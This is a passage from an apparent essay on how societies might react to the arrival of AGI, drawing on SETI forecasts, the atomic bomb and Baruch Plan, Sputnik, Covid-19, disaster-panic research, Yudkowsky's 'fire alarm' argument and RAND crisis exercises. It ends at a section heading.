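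Experts can also be unprepared to find what they are looking for. When the American astronomer Frank Drake began the first modern search for alien signals in 1960, he pointed his telescope at a nearby star and picked up strong pulses about eight seconds apart. Drake later admitted that his team was too surprised to think of the obvious check, which was to turn the telescope away and see whether the pulses stopped. The pulses almost certainly came from an aircraft's radar.

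### The workshops of 1991 and 1992

NASA returned to the subject while preparing its own large radio search. In 1991 and 1992 it sponsored workshops on the social effects of a successful search, and John Billingham, who had long run the agency's work on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), led the resulting report. According to the summary in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022), Billingham's group expected intense and widespread interest, with reactions varying greatly around the world. They took seriously the possibility of both "millennial enthusiasm" and "catastrophic anxiety".

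They were more careful with history than Michael's team had been. They pointed out that many meetings between human societies had benefited both sides, and that no past event was exactly like the detection of an alien signal. They therefore urged caution about predicting reactions from partly similar encounters, and recommended further studies. NASA soon had little use for the advice, because Congress cancelled its search in 1993, about a year after it began.

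A prediction that reactions will vary is hard to get wrong, but it is too general to show which groups would be enthusiastic and which would be frightened. It still has some practical value, because a government that plans only to calm a panic would be poorly prepared if many people worshipped the newcomers or tried to do business with them.

In a 2013 chapter, "Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented", Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist at York University in Toronto, criticises the use of encounters between societies on Earth to forecast what would follow contact with aliens. People who argue about aliens tend to draw on a few famous encounters and reduce them to simple stories. The real histories were long and complicated, and historians still dispute them. Denning thinks the simple versions often reflect the tellers' hopes and fears more than what contact would be like.

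The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that a visit from aliens might turn out as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans. More hopeful writers point to medieval Europe, which gained from Greek learning that reached it through Arabic translations. We can't tell from these events which one a message from another star would resemble.

Denning's objection is very strong against specific forecasts about alien signals, because most of the causes that mattered in the colonial cases are missing. In those cases, outsiders formed an alliance with Tlaxcala, sold guns to a Hawaiian chief and brought disease. A signal from a distant star can't do any of these things, but an AGI could make deals with people and offer one side help against another. Colonial history may therefore be a better guide to AGI than to alien contact, which scholars have more often used it to predict.

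### Who would control the signal

In 2020 Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan argued that the greatest danger from an extraterrestrial signal might come from governments on Earth. They reasoned that even trivial scientific knowledge from a much older civilisation could let one country dominate the rest. In their view only about a dozen observatories could send and receive messages over interstellar distances, so a state might try to take control of them. Even a mistaken belief that a rival was about to gain a monopoly on such knowledge could start a conflict. They recommended protecting observatories roughly as countries protect nuclear power plants, and providing security for the scientists and their families.

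Wright and colleagues accept that governments might behave this way, but they think the scenario is too narrow to plan around. The signal would have to be intelligible and come from one of the nearest stars. It would have to be strong enough to carry a lot of information, yet so weak that only the largest telescopes could detect it. The science in it would have to be advanced enough to produce a decisive weapon and simple enough for people to use quickly. Wright and colleagues compare the recipients to medieval scholars given a translated textbook on nuclear weapons design, who would lack the physics and engineering to understand it, let alone build anything.

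They also argue that heavy security could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. They recommend sharing data openly and teaching policymakers what a detection would involve. This would be consistent with a nonbinding protocol that SETI researchers adopted in 1989, under which discoverers ask others to confirm a signal, announce it promptly and widely, and send no reply before international consultation.

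Their case against a real monopoly is persuasive, but it doesn't fully answer the worry that a government might wrongly believe one exists. They reply that this mistake would come from imagining contact too narrowly, and that education could correct it. Perhaps it could with years of preparation, but a frightened government might not consult astronomers before acting.

Most of these reasons for calm would not apply to AGI. Astronomers in many countries can point a telescope at the same star, but a company can keep a model on its own computers and decide who sees it. The knowledge would also be easier to use, because an AGI could explain its discoveries and answer questions. A government would therefore have more reason to believe that one country could gain a lasting advantage, though it could still be wrong about how close a rival was.

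Openness is a harder choice with AGI than with a signal from extraterrestrials. Astronomers who publish a star's position let others check their claim. A company that published an AGI would let outsiders check it, but would also give the system to anyone who wanted to misuse it. Independent testing might be a compromise if rival governments trusted the testers.

### Calm about microbes

Nearly sixty years after Michael's team asked for continuing research on public attitudes, the psychologists Jung Yul Kwon, Hannah Bercovici, Katja Cunningham and Michael Varnum found that there was still almost no empirical work on reactions to extraterrestrial life. They reported three studies in *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018). All three used software that counts how many words in a text fall into categories such as positive emotion, negative emotion, reward and risk.

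In a pilot study, researchers analysed news coverage of past announcements, including the 1996 claim that a meteorite from Mars contained fossilised microbes. They then asked 501 people online to imagine an announcement that scientists had found microbial life beyond Earth, and to write about how they and humanity would react. In the last study, 256 people read a real newspaper article about the Martian meteorite and wrote down their reactions. A comparison group read an article about scientists creating synthetic life.

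The language was more positive than negative in all three studies, and more about reward than risk. In the combined results, the gap between positive and negative language was about one standard deviation (*g* = 0.98), which is large by the standards of psychology. The gap between reward and risk was slightly smaller (*g* = 0.81).

Counting words is a crude way to measure feelings, because "happy" can count as positive even in "I'm not happy about this". People also tend to use more positive words than negative ones, so some of the gap would probably have appeared whatever the subject. The comparison group helps here, because responses to the Martian microbes were more positive than responses to synthetic life. Although a laboratory-made bacterium is very different from an AGI, that result may also be the most relevant one for AI, since it suggests that people are less enthusiastic about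 new life that scientists make than about new life that scientists find.

People in the imagined-announcement study also expected to react more positively than humanity as a whole. If officials likewise expect the public to react worse than they would themselves, they may withhold news that the public would have taken well.

Even if the studies measured feelings perfectly, they would be weak evidence of how people would react to a capable rival. Fossilised microbes can't compete for anyone's job, take sides in a war or refuse an instruction, so readers could enjoy the news without having to do anything about it. Michael's team had expected this, and wrote in the full report that finding plant life on Mars would probably change Americans' outlook no more than the discovery of the panda had. The team thought the effects of finding a superintelligence were much harder to predict.

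The cases grouped under "contact" differ widely. *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (Voros, 2017) classifies possible discoveries by seven features, including how close the life is, how complex it is, and whether it meant to be found. The supposed Martian microbes were close, since the meteorite was already in a laboratory, but they were simple and long dead. An AGI would be close, complex and active. Varnum later reported mostly positive language in coverage of 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that a few people suspected was an alien spacecraft. That case is slightly more like the arrival of a capable visitor, but 'Oumuamua was already leaving the solar system, and hardly anyone believed it had a crew.

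### Out-of-office replies and ships due in 2040

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a story about an ignored warning in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets the automatic reply "Humanity is currently out of office." Russell later told Time that humanity had "returned to the office" at the end of March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments.

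As the story illustrates, people can have plenty of warning and still do very little. Japan's rulers received Dutch letters about the danger and hardly prepared. Similarly, almost nobody did the research on alien contact that Michael's team had recommended. That neglect was arguably sensible, though, because a detection was unlikely in any given year and NASA had other things to pay for. Showing that inaction is foolish also requires showing that the warning is credible and that preparing early would help.

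Russell's story assumes that people would believe the warning. Most people who received an email from aliens would think it was a hoax, and they would nearly always be right. Warnings about AGI are more credible because anyone can try the current systems, but experts disagree about when it will arrive. Unlike the aliens in the story, some of the people giving the loudest warnings also have something to sell, because they are building the technology, so the public has to work out whether they are sincere or advertising.

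*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) contains a longer version of the comparison. Van Belle, an information systems researcher at the University of Cape Town, imagines that alien ships are on their way to Earth and will arrive in 2040. The aliens have intercepted our broadcasts and read the whole internet. He asks whether we would carry on with our wars and petty quarrels or try to become better before they came. He calls the emergence of sentient AGI an "almost perfectly analogue situation" and considers it much more probable.

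Van Belle mainly asks how such a system would judge us, rather than how people would react to it. But he also asks what kind of aliens we would want on those ships, which exposes a weakness in the comparison. People on Earth could only hope that the aliens were kind, because the crew's character would already be settled. Developers, as van Belle himself stresses, shape the conditions in which AI systems form their views of humanity, and his advice about how to build AI depends on this difference.

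The politics would probably also differ because people build AI. Governments could in principle slow its development, which they could not do with approaching alien ships. But many people have reasons to oppose a slowdown, including investors, employees and customers who already depend on the product, while nobody would profit from alien ships arriving sooner. Michael's team thought a shared external threat might unite humanity, but AI seems more likely to divide it because some people own and profit from it.

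AI models learn from human writing, so they can talk to us in our own languages from the start. Wright and colleagues note that people still can't translate dolphins' messages, and they doubt that we would understand an alien mind any better. An AGI would seem far more familiar, which might prevent some of the fear that aliens would cause, but might also lead people to trust a system whose reasons they didn't understand. Kellermann asks why we think we can understand the motives of civilisations thousands of years ahead of ours. Developers can at least run experiments on AI systems, though a test of today's model might not show what a much more capable one would do.

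A more basic problem with using aliens to predict the reaction to AGI is that predictions about aliens rest largely on colonial history. Arguing from Columbus to aliens and then to AI therefore involves two doubtful steps, where a direct comparison involves one. Alien stories are more useful for getting people to ask whether they would prepare for a powerful newcomer than as evidence of what they would do when it came. The best-studied scenario is a radio signal, but AGI would be closer to a face-to-face meeting, which Michael and colleagues declined to study because it implied too much change for research to be worthwhile.

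Aliens would also arrive once, on a known date, while AI arrives in versions. People get some practice with each release, and institutions get a chance to correct their mistakes. But people also have a reason to put off decisions, because the latest version never looks very different from the one before. Under the 1989 protocol, scientists detect a signal, others confirm it, and only then does anyone discuss a reply. AI developers can't follow that order. They learn what a model can do by talking to it and giving it tasks, so a system could be writing software and answering customers for months before anyone agreed that it was an AGI.

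## Sudden shocks in modern societies: the atomic bomb, Sputnik and Covid-19

The atomic bomb, Sputnik and Covid-19 hit societies with mass media, opinion polls and large modern governments. In this respect they are better evidence than the conquest of the Mexica or forecasts about an alien signal, which are untested because no signal has arrived. Interviewers recorded what ordinary people said within days or weeks of the news, so we don't have to infer their reactions from what their rulers or conquerors wrote.

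### The atomic bomb

Until 6 August 1945, the American government hid the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb, from the public. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. Wartime censors asked editors to print nothing about atomic energy. When the first test lit up the New Mexico desert that July, the army told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. Even Harry Truman, who had been vice-president, got his first full briefing nearly two weeks after he became president.

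The Manhattan Project hid the bomb much better from Americans than from Stalin, who had spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have learned from comparing AI with nuclear weapons, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate. He argues that rivals would stay close behind the leader even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos. A developer who put off safety research until just before building a powerful AI would then have very little time to do it.

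Most Americans welcomed the atomic bomb. In a Gallup poll in the week after Hiroshima, 85% approved of its use on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved. In September, 69% called its development a good thing and 17% a bad thing. But it's hard to separate approval of the weapon from relief that the war had just ended.

Paul Boyer's history *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) shows that people felt relief and dread at the same time. Within hours of the announcement, a bar in Washington was selling an "atomic cocktail", and a cereal company later sent hundreds of thousands of children an atomic bomb ring for 15 cents and a box top. Yet on the evening of 6 August, the radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn was already warning listeners that someone might turn the weapon against them. A few days later, Edward R. Murrow said that victors had seldom ended a war feeling so uncertain and afraid.

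The dread didn't disrupt many people's lives. In 1946 surveys for the Social Science Research Council, many Americans thought that another country might one day use atomic bombs on them, but far fewer said they worried about it much. Some said there was no point worrying about something they couldn't affect, and left the problem to the government. If AGI arrived tomorrow, people could easily call it dangerous in polls and still carry on with their lives as usual.

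Boyer also describes how many atomic scientists deliberately frightened the public in 1945 and 1946, hoping to build support for international control of the bomb. But people who fear the bomb can just as reasonably want their own country to have more bombs, and more Americans came to want this as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Public concern then faded and returned several times, notably in the 1950s, when people learned about radioactive fallout.

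### The offer to give up the bomb

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, formally offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how the offer came about and why it failed.

A group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the first version, which the State Department completed in March. They thought inspections would not be enough, so they wanted an international authority to own all the uranium and other raw material for bombs and to run every activity that could lead to one. It would spread its plants among many countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

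Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. No country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the process would start with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call the survey a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets first, and the United States could then walk away having given up very little.

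The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal within days: all countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, each would set its own penalties for violations, and the veto would stay. The Americans refused because only they had bombs to destroy. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The two countries' combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

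Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for any of several reasons, and that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. They are more interested in the fact that it became official policy at all. Such a disruptive invention, at a time of upheaval in international politics, made officials take seriously a proposal that would normally have looked naive. Officials were also much more willing than the public to consider it. In 1945 roughly seven in ten Americans told pollsters that the United States should keep control of the bomb.

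People who apply the Baruch Plan to AI disagree about what to learn from it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) tentatively concludes that targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. After the plan failed, governments settled for partial measures, including the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency of 1957. By contrast, the Oxford study *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and therefore reconsiders an international monopoly. The Baruch Plan's failure can't settle this disagreement, because it was only one attempt, made by two countries that were becoming enemies.

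Zaidi and Dafoe make much the same point about their own case. A single large shock might have changed the outcome, so they recommend learning from how the participants reasoned rather than from the outcome itself. They also warn that historians know less about the Soviet side. On the five checks, then, the bomb is good evidence that a government ahead of all others may consider giving up its lead, but it is little help in estimating how likely that is.

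The fear that a rival will get the technology first would carry over from the atomic bomb to AGI, as would the mistrust that secrecy causes, but several other features would not. Companies own the leading AI models, whereas governments owned the bomb. When diplomats met in 1946, everyone knew what the bomb had done to two cities, but governments might have to make decisions about AI without having seen any such demonstration. A country that can certainly retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, while nobody knows of a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. People remember the bomb because it was the most dramatic unveiling of a technology in history, so forecasters who start from it will tend to expect the arrival of AGI to be dramatic too.

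### Sputnik

Americans had known for two years that both superpowers planned to launch a satellite, but in 1957 they were surprised that the Soviet Union did it first.

- 4 October 1957: the Soviet Union launches Sputnik, a metal ball of about 84 kilograms with a radio transmitter.
- 3 November: Sputnik 2 carries a dog, Laika, into orbit.
- 6 December: an American rocket rises about a metre and explodes in front of television cameras.
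- 31 January 1958: the United States launches its first satellite, Explorer 1.
- 7 February: the Defense Department sets up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund advanced military technology.
- 29 July: President Eisenhower signs the law that creates NASA, which opens on 1 October.
- 2 September: he signs the National Defense Education Act, which provides about a billion dollars over four years for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

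The polls don't fit very well with the popular story that a terrified public forced the government to act after Sputnik. When Gallup interviewed people in Washington and Chicago that October, only about half thought Sputnik was a serious blow to American prestige, and around six in ten expected the United States to make the next big advance. The pollster Samuel Lubell, who talked to voters at the time, found little panic and noticed that their views closely matched what the White House was saying. Donald Michael, who led the Brookings study of space and society, reviewed the surveys in 1960 and concluded that journalists and politicians had attributed to the public an alarm that most people didn't feel.

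Politicians and experts were more alarmed, or at least said so. The physicist Edward Teller compared the launch to Pearl Harbor, and Senator Lyndon Johnson opened hearings in November. Eisenhower stayed calm, partly because spy flights over the Soviet Union had given him some reason to doubt that the Soviet missile programme was far ahead. He couldn't say this in public without revealing the flights, so he looked complacent. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap", but the United States turned out to be ahead. Mueller (2005), in *Simplicity and Spook*, argues that Americans have commonly exaggerated foreign threats since at least 1945, and that overreaction itself does economic damage.

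Congress moved quickly on education because much of the work was already done. Members of both houses had been preparing student aid bills before Sputnik's launch, and had struggled for years to pass anything like them. A Senate clerk, Stewart McClure, later took credit for seeing the opening Sputnik offered and for putting the word "defense" in the bill's title. Sputnik therefore affected when Congress acted more than what it wanted to do. If AGI had a similar effect, the first laws after its arrival would come from proposals written beforehand, so it would matter a great deal who had written them.

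Sputnik is therefore most useful as evidence of how a rival's visible success gives politicians a reason to pass measures that some of them already wanted. AGI would probably involve a similar rivalry. But Sputnik put nobody out of work and required nothing of ordinary people, so their calm in 1957 is weak evidence of how people would behave if a machine could replace them at work.

Sputnik is also famous because of the government action that followed it. In 1959 Soviet probes became the first to hit the Moon and the first to photograph its far side, but the United States founded no new agency in response to either. In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment". People now apply the phrase to many events, most of which did not lead to an agency like NASA. Counting all of them would give a much lower rate of dramatic government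 action than counting Sputnik alone.

### Covid-19

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, reported 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January, and on 20 January the government confirmed that it was spreading between people. It sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million, three days later. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January.

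In February, most Western governments responded by restricting travel and tracing imported cases. In March, they changed course within about two weeks. Italy's national lockdown began on 10 March, the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March, and the British prime minister told people to stay at home on 23 March. By early April, governments had told about half the world's people to stay at home.

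Delay was harmful because the virus spread exponentially. If cases double every three days, as they did in some early outbreaks, a government that waits three weeks faces 128 times as many, after seven doublings. Three weeks is very quick for a legislature to act, so the pandemic was sudden in the sense used here, even though scientists had predicted something like it for years.

Many people cut back on going out before they were ordered to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare neighbouring American areas with different rules. Visits to shops and other businesses fell by about 60 percentage points that spring, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. People were mostly responding to news of the disease.

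A few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote down its lessons for AI in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She takes the term "slow takeoff" from the researcher Paul Christiano. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% for the world economy now.

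Krakovna argues that the response to Covid-19 undermines one reason some people find a slow takeoff reassuring, which is that institutions would have time to learn from earlier AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Institutions had all three opportunities with Covid-19, and most missed them. They had learned from the SARS outbreak of 2003, but people without symptoms could spread the new virus, so some of the lessons didn't apply. Western countries had at least a month's warning, and most failed to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. Well into March, people could still call the virus "just like the flu" and seem sensible, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before there was agreement and risk looking hysterical.

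Krakovna is right about most Western governments, but some others did much better. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on the day of the first report. After a bad outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that it could approve tests quickly in an emergency, and it approved the first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020. Both had recent and painful experience of a similar disease. This supports Krakovna's later, slightly more hopeful comment that institutions can improve with practice, as when governments responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. It also fits her doubts, because the practice helped most when the next threat closely resembled the last.

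The early weeks of Covid-19 in 2020 are more like an AI takeoff that lasts months than one that lasts years. For a slower takeoff, the better comparison may be the decade before, when governments knew about the risk of a pandemic and prepared badly for it. Health ministries could also count cases and deaths every day, but nobody publishes a daily measure of how close AI is to becoming dangerous. Hardly anyone profited from the virus, and everyone wanted it gone, which isn't true of AI. Other pandemics offer different lessons. In 2009 governments moved fairly quickly against a new swine flu, it proved milder than they had feared, and critics accused them of overreacting.

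### Waking up in time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the early months of the pandemic to predict that governments would act on AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he recalled that in February 2020 it seemed strange to say that the country was about to shut down, but it soon did, and Congress spent trillions of dollars. He expected AI to follow a similar course, with the mood in Washington turning sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the United States government running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

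So far he looks right that AI would get leaders' attention, but wrong, or early, about government control. By October 2026 American leaders were talking openly about superintelligence, but they relied largely on voluntary agreements and talks with other governments, and private companies still built the leading models. Nothing resembled March 2020, when governments closed whole industries within days. His deadline for a government project hasn't passed, so that part of the forecast could still prove right.

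Krakovna and Aschenbrenner both describe the pandemic fairly accurately, but they reach different conclusions because she concentrates on the wasted warning and he concentrates on the enormous reaction that followed. Both could happen with AGI, in that order. But in March 2020 hospitals were filling up, and governments could respond by keeping people apart, as people had done in epidemics for centuries. An AI system that worked well and made money would give governments no such visible emergency to justify acting, and there is no equally familiar remedy.

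### Crowds and the people in charge of them

Disaster researchers have looked for mass panic for decades and have rarely found it, though forecasts of the reaction to AGI often include it. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) quotes the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, who could hardly name more than "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic across nearly 700 field studies. American researchers who studied the bombed cities of Germany and Japan after the Second World War found terror and grief but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight during the Tokyo firestorm.

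In 1977 a fire broke out at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, where about 1,200 people were in one room. Staff told them to leave, and most queued calmly at two side exits. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and flames came in, but they didn't attack each other to get out. The fire killed 165 people, and Clarke thinks more would have lived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner.

According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually panic only when four conditions occur together: they believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. News of an AGI would rarely meet these conditions, because there would be no physical exit to run to.

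This research defines panic narrowly, though, which partly explains its result. Quarantelli himself came to doubt that "panic", a word from everyday speech, belonged in social science. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, also finds it difficult to link panic to what people do in evacuations. Someone who sells shares after an AI announcement, or who stockpiled toilet paper in March 2020, isn't panicking in the researchers' sense, but if enough people do the same, they can still empty shelves or make a market fall sharply. Nearly all the studies also deal with fires, storms and other physical dangers that threaten everyone in a place at once and soon pass, conditions in which people often help each other. People might not show the same solidarity if a threat to jobs lasted for years and benefited some at others' expense.

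Officials tend to expect much more panic than there is. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, company representatives failed to tell the public, and even government officials, how serious it was, because they wanted to prevent panic. In March 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked to play down Covid-19 for the same reason. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argue that people in authority can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, with examples including the 2001 anthrax attacks. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", so it shows what can happen more than how often it does.

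A company that found a dangerous ability in its model might keep quiet for the same reason, and it would also have a commercial motive. Clarke warns that this kind of reassurance makes people distrustful once they learn the truth. The US Army, for instance, insisted that no gas could escape while it was destroying its old chemical weapons. When some did, many people stopped believing the Army's promises.

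Officials who expect panic often have in mind the 1938 broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, which Orson Welles presented partly as news bulletins. But in a telephone survey of 5,000 households that night, only about 2% said they were listening to it; a comedy show on another network was far more popular. Newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio, covered the panic extensively. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated in 1940 that over a million people had been frightened, but he relied heavily on interviews with 135 people, most of whom his team had picked because they had been frightened. The historian A. Brad Schwartz later read nearly 2,000 letters that listeners had sent to Welles and the government, and found that some of the writers had been terrified but most had not.

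### Smoke without an alarm

The queue at the supper club shows the opposite danger, that people will react too slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, made this case in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), claiming that no event before AGI would make it obvious to everyone that it was time to act.

He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% went to report it. When a student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, only 10% did. When all three people in the room were real participants, someone reported the smoke in just three of eight groups, although it became thick enough to make them cough.

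Someone reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups of three. If each member had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the figure should have been about 98%, since the chance of all three failing to report it would have been 0.25³, or about 1.6%. There were only eight groups, but the gap is much too big to be due to chance.

Yudkowsky thinks each person tries to look calm while checking on the others, who are doing the same, so they all conclude that nothing is wrong. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave when they hear one, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will look silly for going.

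With AGI, he expects many warning signs that people can always explain away. When a machine does something impressive, observers can decide that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Scientists outside the leading project can't see how close it is to AGI, and even those inside may not know. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. One reader compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1, where the expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the final roll.

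The ARC-AGI-3 results fit Yudkowsky's account quite well, because people could still argue about whether a model with a nearly perfect score was an AGI. But he chose his historical examples because the experts in them were wrong. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about the bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, and the Manhattan Project eventually followed. There had been no public alarm, and it took only a few people willing to risk looking foolish to get the government to act.

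In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, agrees that people understate their fears in company, but doubts that alarms are how they usually escape danger. In a televised rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed in their seats even though a smoke alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died had been in its restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

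Grace thinks concern normally builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. She admits this may be too slow for AI. But on her account people can choose when to join in, so they have options besides acting now or waiting for a signal that never comes.

She also questions whether embarrassment explains the experiment. In an earlier study by the same psychologists, people were slower to help someone having a seizure when they believed others could hear it too, even though the others couldn't see how they reacted. Perhaps they assumed somebody else would help. If each government similarly expected another to act on AGI, making it respectable to worry wouldn't help much.

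The experiment is sound evidence of a mechanism, but it is a big step to apply a result from three students in a smoky room to whole countries over several years. Societies have newspapers, opposition parties and people whose job is to look for threats. Bystanders are also more likely to act when the danger is obvious. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of security-camera footage of public fights in three places, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time. Help was most likely when the most people were around. A fight is hard to mistake for anything else, but the students could tell themselves that the smoke was steam. Warnings about AGI seem more like the smoke, at least until something goes badly and visibly wrong.

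Whether a fire alarm for AGI ever goes off depends partly on what counts as one. *AI fire alarm scenarios* defines it as an event after which about 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, a writer on AI safety, did when it was written. That could happen without any agreement among the public. Grace would rather build an alarm than wait for one. People could choose a measurable result in advance, get respected authorities to endorse it, and settle what each company or ministry must do when a model reaches it. Agreeing beforehand matters because, once the result comes in, those with something to lose will argue that it doesn't count.

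Even if a threshold were agreed, people would need to be used to obeying it. Another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that we leave a building when the fire alarm rings largely because we had to practise at school. Governments have begun to rehearse for AI in a similar way, by role-playing crises.

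## Crisis exercises about the day after AGI

Most rehearsals for an AI crisis are tabletop exercises, in which people play roles and respond to a scenario written in advance. The American research institute RAND has run many of them, using a format it developed in the early 1990s to study nuclear crises. Around October 2025, Girven, a member of RAND's team, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios. An undated web page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the total in the hundreds.

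The participants respond to AI itself, unlike Moctezuma's court or the American public of 1957, and many have held jobs like the ones they role-play. But they know the event is fictional.

### How a session works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up of these exercises. A session lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 participants. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor.

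In the first turn, an expert briefs participants on a crisis. They ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and participants reconsider their advice. Some groups also ask what could have prevented the crisis. RAND analysts then go through the notes to identify the judgments that decisions depended on, the capabilities participants wanted, and the plans (or "playbooks") that someone should have written beforehand.

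Each scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Smith and colleagues simulate crises because they expect American policy on AGI to come more from reacting to crises than from laws passed in advance. Since the exercises start with a sudden shock, they can't help us decide whether there will be one. They are also little help in understanding a slow arrival, in which ministries would have years to reorganise.

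### A company claims to have AGI

The published scenario closest to a sudden arrival of AGI is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies first report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

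The participants had to judge whether the company's technical claims, and those implied by China's timetable, were true. They wanted the government to become much better at judging such claims. Advisers would have the same difficulty with a real announcement, because the company would know far more about its system than they did and would have a reason to exaggerate. Even an honest company might have crossed a threshold for AGI that other experts didn't accept.

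Participants' sense of urgency depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain an important advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Some participants worried more about falling behind China than about AI itself, and wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Others put safety first and were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

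Skipping procedure for this reason is dangerous because legal review and consultation between departments, though slow, are how a government discovers its mistakes. The officials most certain that they had no time for these steps would be the least likely to find out if they were wrong. People can be sure they are behind when they are ahead, as with Kennedy's "missile gap". Still, the hurried officials would sometimes be right, and governments lost a good deal by waiting in early 2020.

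RAND Europe ran related exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, which was not an AGI, for large-scale cyberattacks. The model's developer was a national champion that the government had publicly backed and funded.

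The officials had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model themselves, so they relied on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise a company it was paying. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model for anyone to download, with few safeguards. The government had been able to pressure the first company, but pressure would do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

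In all three countries, the officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They wanted to agree in advance on what would count as one, which is close to Grace's proposal for building a fire alarm. This somewhat supports her idea, though all three groups faced the same scenario. They also found international negotiations too slow to help much during the crisis.

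### An attack that nobody claims

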